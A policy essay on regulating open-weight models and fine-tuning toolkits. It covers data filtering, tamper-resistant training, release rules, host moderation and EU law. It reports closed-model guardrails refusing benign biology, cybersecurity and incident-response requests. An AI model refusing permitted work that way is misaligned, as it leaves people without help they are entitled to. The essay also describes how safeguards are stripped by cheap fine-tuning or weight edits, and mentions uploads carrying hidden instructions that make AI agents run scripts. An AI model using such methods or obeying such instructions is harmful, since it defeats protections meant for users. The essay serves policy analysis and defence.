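Defenders stress the benefit to independent safety research most. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, so other scientists can't repeat experiments on them. The safeguards on closed models can also make some studies impossible. Kapoor and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2022), who needed models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

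Other work needs the training software as well as the weights. Lee and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make the small open model GPT-2 less toxic, then examined its internals and found that the training had bypassed the model's toxic tendencies without erasing them. This finding helps explain why safeguards are fragile, and a researcher could not have made it by sending questions to a company's chatbot. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues that safety methods developed on small open models carry over to the largest ones, and proposes requiring laboratories to publish a small counterpart of each leading model for this purpose.

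The same knowledge can help attackers. Some removal tools build on Andrew Arditi's research into how models represent refusal, and he told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about the results. Licensed access for approved researchers might preserve some of this work, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a company has an interest in who studies its failures.

Small developers use the tools to align models for people whom the large companies serve badly. Kapoor and colleagues cite Pipatanakul and colleagues (2023), who adapted an open model to Thai. A model that answers well in English may be wrong about what is polite, legal or dangerous in another language, and local developers can correct this by training it on their own examples. Hospitals and banks can also fine-tune a model on their own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Interconnects, a newsletter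 on AI, warns that cutting off the supply of new, better open models would "demolish" the American businesses that fine-tune and serve them. The size of these economic benefits is uncertain, and in 2024 Kapoor and colleagues called it largely undocumented.

Open tools also let people repair a model when its developer won't. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided or answered with the Chinese government's line. Most people outside the Chinese government would call this a repair, but technically Perplexity removed refusals, and no rule based only on the software could distinguish that from an attack.

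Guardrails can block legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found after AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which required submitting many real attack commands. The models' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It ran the model on its own computers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

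This is good evidence for open weights but weaker evidence for open toolkits. A security team can run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any preference optimisation. It needs a toolkit when the available open model also refuses the work, or when it wants to adapt the model to its own systems.

### Alignment as a censor's tool

*The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines the danger of adding safeguards. Most arguments about misuse assume that safeguards are good and that the danger lies in removing them. But a developer can use the same training to make a model refuse questions about bombs or about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann count such training as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or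 serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest it.

Ball and Hackemann find examples at every stage of a model's development. Chinese companies filter politically unwelcome material out of pretraining data. For post-training, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. After release, a company can change a model's behaviour just by editing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. Such edits apparently moved Elon Musk's Grok towards his political views. Censorship can also spread by accident, as when some Western models give censored answers in Simplified Chinese because government filtering shaped the Chinese text they learned from.

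They recommend independent audits with standard tests for suppressed information and political bias. They also want competition among many models, so that no company or government decides what everyone can learn, as well as better public education and more candour from researchers about how others could misuse their work. They explicitly reject halting alignment research, because models without safeguards would make it easier for criminals and terrorists to harm people.

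The paper makes no recommendation about fine-tuning libraries. It focuses on governments and the original developers of models, and leaves out people who fine-tune them because they have fewer resources and less reach. But its reasoning can be used to argue against restricting the libraries. Governments and large companies have their own training software, so restricting TRL would not reduce their power over what models refuse. It would mainly hinder small developers who might offer an alternative and outside auditors who want to retrain a model to find out what it withholds.

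This inference has limits. Several large companies could provide competing models without letting the public change them, and auditors could work under licence. People can also want many differently aligned models without wanting models that have no safeguards.

### Refusal as censorship

Some developers of removal tools go much further. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann calls safety alignment "censorship", and told Stokel-Walker that removing it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, a model is a tool that belongs to its user, and its manufacturer should not decide which questions an adult may ask. Astral Codex Ten expresses a milder form of the same concern, that people who depend on AI they can't own may end up as "corporate serfs".

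Ball and Hackemann describe a related libertarian argument without endorsing it. People can write extremist pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every document. Tricks for getting around a model's safeguards could also serve as "freedom insurance" for people under repressive governments, much as virtual private networks help them reach blocked websites.

The complaint has some basis, because safeguards often refuse harmless requests. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, recalls that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 turned down benign questions about biology and cybersecurity. The comparison with Word is weak, though, because a word processor records a plan its user already has, whereas a capable model can supply missing parts of one. Declining to write ransomware also withholds labour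 rather than suppressing an idea.

Even a company that sells stripped models doesn't treat every refusal as censorship. Wright describes a Palo Alto start-up that advertises AI which "doesn't say no" for security testing, yet won't let its models produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company makes the same kind of judgement as the developers it criticises but draws the line elsewhere. The censorship argument therefore supports general toolkits better than it supports removal tools, which strip refusals wholesale. With a general toolkit, a developer can retrain a model to discuss Tiananmen Square while keeping its refusals on weapons.

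### A safe harbour for open weights

Most arguments for leaving the tools open are arguments against government action. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer (October 2026), instead calls on governments to promote openness. The proposal concerns model weights, but it would also determine which models are available to American users of the toolkits.

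One argument for leaving the tools open starts from the popularity of Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The companies that make them are subject to China's laws and content rules, and independent testing found their safeguards far easier to bypass than those of American models. Developers use them anyway, mainly because they are cheap. Any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. American laboratories release open models only occasionally, which makes it hard for businesses to plan around them. They hold back even older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a better one.

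The same laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation without facing claims of collusion. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection commit in return to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The public would then get a regular supply of American models to run and modify.

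The bargain depends on how badly the laboratories want antitrust protection. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighs whether existing law already allows competitors to cooperate on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. If existing law or new guidance is enough, or if Congress grants the protection without conditions, a laboratory has little reason to accept a duty to release its weights. A loose definition of "capable" would also weaken the bargain, since a company could meet it by releasing obsolete models.

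The proposal also differs from a simple defence of openness because it requires a risk evaluation. A laboratory would have to withhold a model that failed, however useful its weights might be to researchers. Because anyone could fine-tune a released model with a public toolkit, testing it only with its safeguards intact would reveal little about what people could make it do soon after release.

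## The case for acting on the model before its weights are released

A toolkit such as TRL can only change how a model uses what it has already learned, or train it on data that the user supplies. The toolkit itself contains no knowledge of viruses or software flaws, so the harm it can do depends mostly on the weights. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would still contain very little knowledge if someone trained it to answer every question. Some researchers conclude that whoever releases capable weights has the duty to prevent misuse.

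The developer is well placed to carry out that duty. It chooses the training data, can test the model in private, and is the last party that can decide not to release it. There are also far fewer developers than potential toolkit users, because few companies can afford to train a leading model from scratch, while millions of people can download a toolkit.

A developer releasing an open-weight model has to build any protection into the weights. Companies with closed models also screen requests and answers with separate programs, but in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone running an open-weight model can switch such programs off. The developer can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, or train the safeguards so that later changes to the weights don't easily undo them.

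### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If a developer filters texts on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, an attacker who removes the model's refusals still has to teach it the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on larger models than earlier public studies had used. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological threats. They measured only proxy knowledge, meaning facts about virology and laboratory technique that are harmless in themselves but overlap with what an attacker would need to know.

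Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checked whether the rest were actually about that subject. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

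The team also tried a stronger filter, which skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage of training on higher-quality text. Using the classifier in the final stage cut the share removed there to 5%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged, so a blocklist alone evidently discards a lot of ordinary science.

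The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when chance is 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent loss outside biology.

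The researchers then trained the filtered models on the subject they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the removed knowledge either, but it quickly disabled a leading post-training defence. This matters to ordinary users of Unsloth or Axolotl, who might otherwise disable a safeguard by accident while training a model to follow their house style.

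In absolute terms the barrier is modest. Three hundred million tokens is about one eighteen-hundredth of what the models saw in training, and the longest attack took 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor per hour, that attack would cost about $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. They expect good data to be the scarcer input, since the documents and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. But they also say the relation between the effort spent on such data and its effect on a model is not well understood, so the $200,000 is at best a rough guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

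The protection from filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave each to the models with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, stopped them from using the supplied text, but no defence withstood the combination of supplied text and further training.

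An attacker could connect a filtered model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search engine can look things up without the model. That is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where a model could find, compare and use many documents faster than a novice could. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They say the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

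Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost anything. They also tried teaching their models false biology, which did not help and often raised the models' scores on the test.

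These were small, text-only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and they could not compete with other open models of their size. The result is good evidence that filtering can work, but it is unclear how well it would work on a model hundreds of times larger, which may learn more from each document the filter misses.

### Training safeguards to resist modification

A developer that has already pretrained a model without filtering can try to improve the tamper resistance of its safeguards, which is the degree to which they survive later changes to the weights.

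One approach is to rehearse the attack. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, a program repeatedly copies the model during training, fine-tunes the copy towards harmful answers, and measures how harmful it has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

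$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[H(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,R(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is a simulated attack, $a(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack, and $H$ measures how harmful the attacked model is. $R$ measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost, and $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts. For $H$, TAR uses the DPO loss with refusals labelled as the preferred answers. Users of TRL apply the same formula to tone and format, so restricting software that implements it would also hinder this way of hardening models.

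Another defence, SEAM, by Wang and colleagues, trains a model so that any further training towards harmful answers also worsens its general performance. An attacker who persists should end up with a model that performs badly on every task.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found that inexpensive attacks weakened both defences, one far more than the other.

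The inventors of a defence often report that it survives thousands of harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues find that when other teams test such defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that current methods can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. One reason is that a developer can prepare only for the attacks it thinks of. The deeper problem is probably that all these methods leave the harmful knowledge in the weights, which is why the institute's researchers rank the curation of training data among the most important measures and treat tamper-resistant fine-tuning as a task for future research.

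### Gaps in the evidence

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems, several of which affect whether lawmakers could require these techniques. Filtering training data has worked for broad scientific domains but not for some narrower topics, and Wallace and colleagues (2025) found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Nobody knows whether a large model can work out dangerous facts from the harmless documents that a filter lets through. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

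Removing harmful skills from a model is especially difficult in cybersecurity, because the skills for attacking and defending software overlap so closely that removing one may remove the other. It is easier in biology, since most customers would never notice that a model lacked specialist knowledge of virology.

Testing of tamper resistance is also immature. Researchers have mostly studied attacks by fine-tuning, but people can modify weights in other ways, and a safeguard that survives one kind of change can fail against another. Without an agreed set of tests, a developer could choose only attacks its model survives. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether tamper resistance can ever be a meaningful obstacle, because an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

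A developer could publish part of a model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers for a trial period, but researchers don't know how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing layers. Hidden marks in the weights could help investigators trace models derived from the original, but ordinary modifications can erase the marks.

Casper and colleagues also read the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release, and only gpt-oss's included tests of what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Companies may do more than they report, but a law requiring tamper-resistant safeguards in 2026 would mandate a practice that no leading open developer had described using a year earlier.

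### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI was one of two Chinese companies that took unusual precautions with open models in 2026. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It kept the general coding data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

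*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3, released three months earlier, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the model gained the rest without the cyber data.

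Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) adds that the company removed cyber data from an intermediate training stage and from its reinforcement learning environments, but did not repeat the pretraining. Unlike the pretraining filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, this left in place whatever K3's base model had learned about hacking. The jump from 33% to 81% suggests that skill at attacking software grows with general coding skill. If so, no developer could remove the hacking skill without losing much of the coding skill.

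Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained for these abilities by letting the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and spent two weeks on further safety tests before publishing the weights on 28 August.

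A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Casper and colleagues had examined ten models, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5, whose documentation mentioned none of the safeguards they looked for.

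The practical protection was weaker. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But someone running the weights at home can leave out or remove all of these safeguards, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after release. The licence requires a security review, but IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that this applies only to organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so it would not cover a gang of fraudsters.

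The delay probably helped defenders most. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. The partners had two weeks to look for more before everyone else could, which is a short time to repair software that thousands of organisations must each update.

### Rules for release

Both companies acted voluntarily. Casper and colleagues observe that private developers have little incentive to build robust safeguards for open models, which is an argument for requiring some precautions.

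In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that did not become law. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and assess whether the model could cause or materially enable mass casualties or certain kinds of damage totaling at least $500 million. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

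Under the bill, a version that somebody else had fine-tuned still counted as a derivative of the original model unless the fine-tuning used more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The fine-tuning example in the discussion of export law uses about one nineteen-millionth of that, so the original developer's duty of care would have covered practically every stripped model. Many supporters of open models opposed the bill because it placed responsibility on whoever releases the weights. They argued that no company could answer for everything strangers might do with its weights, and that cautious companies would stop publishing them.

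Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but has no comparable ban on risky releases.

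At the federal level, by contrast, an executive order of 2 June 2026, which Forkast identifies as EO 14409, led to a White House framework for voluntary review of the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the plan, who said it would focus on the top products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models.

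The exemption covers open models, which need review more urgently than closed ones. A company can still patch or withdraw a closed model if a review misses a problem, but it can't recall open weights. The exemption does have a rationale, since open models are less capable than the best closed ones and the administration doesn't want to lose ground to China.

The UK AI Security Institute calls it crucial to measure, before an open release, the worst that a model can do after hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025 by training the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than other available models, and released the gpt-oss weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this approach sensible but object that the models OpenAI used for comparison keep changing. They propose shared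 standards in tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. For the most dangerous models, only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights.

Such tiers would be easier to administer than the review of removal tools discussed earlier, because there are few models to examine and their developers are known. Deciding what a developer must show would be the hard part. No current safeguard reliably survives tampering, so an examiner who assumes that someone will remove a model's safeguards has to judge what the model can do without them. If the result is bad, the developer can only filter the training data and retrain, delay the release, or keep the weights closed.

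### When one developer declines

The unilateralist's curse applies to models too, because a person planning an attack needs only one good unprotected model. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so an attacker could use that model instead of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's cuts lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points, but by a rough estimate they lowered the best score available to the public by at most 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%.

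Moonshot's stated aim also depends on what rivals do, because a company that promises only not to extend the frontier can keep that promise and still release a more dangerous model once a rival has. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models depends on rivals in the same way.

The objection is decisive against a national ban on open weights. Hedlin argues that an American withdrawal would leave the rest of the world to run Chinese models. The objection has less force against filtering, at least in biology. The classifier added less than 1% to the cost of training, and the missing knowledge has little commercial value, so a developer gains almost nothing by declining to filter. Security skills do have commercial value. Z.ai used them to advertise GLM-5.3, and a competitor that removed them from its own model would lose customers to Z.ai.

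Withholding weights can also delay attackers even if only some companies do it, because only a company with enormous computing resources can replace a leading model, whereas a competent programmer can rewrite a withheld fine-tuning library. The length of the delay is uncertain, and it is shrinking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by six to ten months at the start of 2025, compared with the four to seven months that the UK institute estimated more recently. During that time, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable open model.

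Hedlin would counter defection by making safer models more attractive. He wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety criteria, and to favour such models in its own purchasing. He also wants closed laboratories to sell the right to train open models on their outputs. These measures could change which models most businesses run, and therefore how many systems have safeguards that fail by accident, but a determined attacker could still download the same models as before.

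This would require the countries that produce the leading open models to agree on what not to release. China's draft export controls provide some basis for an agreement, since they would prohibit exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. Hedlin suggests that the United States share its methods for making open models safer with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two governments could agree more easily if both had frontier open models to restrain. But the United States is in a weak position to ask China to review open releases while the US framework exempts them.

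## The case for rules on hosts, services and users

Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model on a home computer, and the authorities are unlikely to notice. But a stripped model reaches thousands of people only if a website hosts it, and people without powerful computers need a company to run it for them. Some people would therefore regulate those websites and companies and prosecute users who do harm, while accepting that private removal is almost impossible to prevent. Most hosts and services have names, addresses and bank accounts, so a court can order them to stop.

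In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of AI models stripped of their safeguards. One member, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that people download the models and the removal tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. Both sites have owners and published rules, which makes regulation easier.

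### How many stripped models there are

NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models stripped of their safeguards by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The method edits the weights directly instead of training the model further. NPR also cited research by NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that this method produced most of the stripped models on the site. So restricting training toolkits such as TRL would probably have kept few stripped models off the site. Nobody has counted the stripped models that people keep private, and people may have used other methods to make those.

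Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched more widely and found 8,608 repositories (the folders in which users publish models) across 1,303 accounts. This total isn't comparable with NPR's because the search used keywords for many kinds of modification, including "roleplay", so it also counted models made for interactive fiction. One of the accounts with the most repositories is called AlignmentResearch, which suggests that some of the repositories belong to safety researchers. Even with these included, the total was about 0.4% of the models on the site in September 2025.

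The repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As with the toolkits, one person can account for many downloads.

Those downloads are concentrated in a few accounts, which matters more to a regulator than the total. One account had 21.5% of them, the top five had 60.6%, and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The study's abstract gives the 60% share to the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, which can't be right if 20 accounts had nearly 86%.) Hugging Face could have affected most of the downloads by acting against 20 accounts. The effect might not last, because several of the largest accounts mainly convert other people's models into formats that suit home computers, and someone else could convert the same models within days.

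### Hugging Face's policy and its enforcement

Hugging Face already has rules that could cover some stripped models. Its content policy, dated April 2025 and tracked in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires users to take steps before uploading to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The policy also bans content designed to disrupt or damage systems or to gain unauthorised access, and it provides for immediate action against clear violations. The company can remove content and close accounts. It can also moderate other uploads case by case, though ConductAtlas observes that the clause allowing this gives no criteria.

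The ban on attack tools depends on what a model is designed for, and a model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for attacks. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted its conditions, and that other uploaders were advertising models for offensive security. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and not the others. If it removed the model because of the marketing, an uploader can comply by changing the description without changing the weights.

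The company has some excuse. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explains that models are hard to moderate because they keep changing and can produce increasingly diverse content. Malware is easier to scan for. *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that a partner company checks models on the site for malicious code. No comparable scan can establish what a model is for. The site could test whether each model refuses dangerous requests, but a model that has only been pretrained might fail even though nobody has removed any safeguards from it.

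Hugging Face can act decisively when a violation is plain. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark found five repositories with harmful files, several of them disguised as models with their safeguards removed. Two carried a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Cornelißen (2026) confirmed in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the site had disabled all five by 29 November.

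Its record on sexual deepfakes is worse, even though its policy forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent. In July 2025 Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the site hosted dozens of models for making pornographic images of celebrities. Hugging Face removed some after the journalists sent it links, but left others up and didn't ban the most active uploaders. A year later the watchdog AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site and got a fake nude from seven of them with a simple request. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, adds that only 3% of tools had any moderation. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police's reporting service for illegal content,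 according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

Although these were image tools rather than stripped language models, they are good evidence of how far a host will enforce its own rules. If Hugging Face needed outsiders to find violations of a clear rule, it is unlikely to enforce a vague one consistently without legal pressure. But a law would need to be clearer than the present policy. A law requiring hosts to "remove models designed for cyberattacks" would leave the company making the same guesses as now, but with fines for wrong ones. Its safest response would be to delete legitimate security research as well.

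Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, agreed on 3 September 2026, could change how the site enforces its rules. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. The site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when the purchase was announced. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promises that it will stay open to models from every developer. Nvidia has more to lose from a lawsuit than a start-up, which may make it stricter. But it may also be reluctant to remove models, because it sells the chips on which people run them and developers might leave a site that deleted their work too readily.

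### Companies that train or run models for customers

People who lack the hardware or skill to fine-tune a model can pay a company to do it. The company can check who the customer is, what the training data contains, how the finished model behaves and, if it also runs the model, what the customer asks. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data for unsafe examples using its moderation system and a checker based on GPT-4.

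These checks miss some cases. Halawi and colleagues reported in 2024 that they got a harmful model past a commercial service's checks on both the training data and the finished model. A year earlier, Qi and colleagues had found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, which a data filter can't catch. Filters also block legitimate users. An email provider that wants a model to recognise phishing has to train it on phishing emails, and a company teaching its model to refuse dangerous requests has to train it on examples of them. Testing the finished model avoids some of these mistakes because it measures the result, but it depends on whether the provider asks the model the right questions.

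A provider that keeps the weights can keep watching for misuse and switch the model off. With open-weight models, the customer can often download the modified model and use it elsewhere, so the provider has to catch any problem before the download. A company that only rents out processors sees even less. It knows who pays and how long the machines run, but customers with confidential work, such as banks, would object if it read their files.

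Checking customers' identities is less intrusive. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, partly to counter malicious cyber activity. Verification wouldn't reveal that a customer had used an hour of rented computing to remove a model's safeguards, but it would give investigators a name if the model was later used in a crime.

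Companies that sell access to stripped models are the easiest to regulate, because they take payments and can refuse a customer or a request. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes one that sells subscriptions to open-weight models without their safeguards and advertises them for uses including security testing. The start-up Wright describes shows that a service can drop most refusals and still keep some limits. Sokhansanj notes that the largest open models may need substantial cloud computing. Rules on services therefore affect access to the most capable stripped models more than access to small ones, which run on a laptop.

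A law could require these services to identify customers, keep records and cut off anyone who uses a model for a crime. Security firms would have to trust the services with records of their clients' weaknesses, so limits on who can read those records would matter too.

### The EU threshold for modified models

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, roughly the person or company that puts the model on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who strips a model's safeguards and republishes it usually does not become the provider of a new model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a modifier may become a provider by significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume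 such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* states more firmly that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass that threshold.

Cheap removal comes nowhere near it. Sokhansanj cites a study in which about an hour on a consumer graphics card was enough to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every dangerous request it had previously refused. Suppose the model was the version with 13 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the original training took

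$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, and a third of that is about $5.2 \times 10^{22}$. A card that performs 100 trillion operations a second gets through $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ in an hour, or about one part in 144,000 of the threshold. It would have to run for more than 16 years to make its owner a provider.

The law firm Freshfields explains that modifiers who don't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, should use a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. The same card would need over 1,000 years to reach the higher threshold and about ten and a half years to reach the lower one.

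The Commission sensibly set the computation threshold high to spare the many businesses that adapt a model for ordinary work. Lowering it wouldn't solve the problem, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its report format may use more computation than someone who removes the safeguards, and editing the weights directly takes hardly any. A threshold low enough to cover removing safeguards would also cover nearly every customised model in Europe.

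A rule aimed at models stripped of their safeguards would have to depend on what the modifier did. Lawmakers could, for example, place a duty on anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result. Under the EU threshold, a person who does this does not take on a provider's duties, even though that person knows best what has changed.

### Bans on purpose-built tools

Lawmakers have gone further where a tool's output is almost always harmful. The EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The new provisions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting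 nudification apps*, so there is no enforcement record yet.

The ban also covers tools without an obvious purpose. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not market a system for making such images, or a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent their creation. The ban applies to deployers too, the people and organisations that use the systems. The requirement for safety measures is more relevant to open models, because a general image generator can violate it even if its developer never intended such use. It isn't clear whether a safeguard counts as "reasonable" if any user can remove it in an hour.

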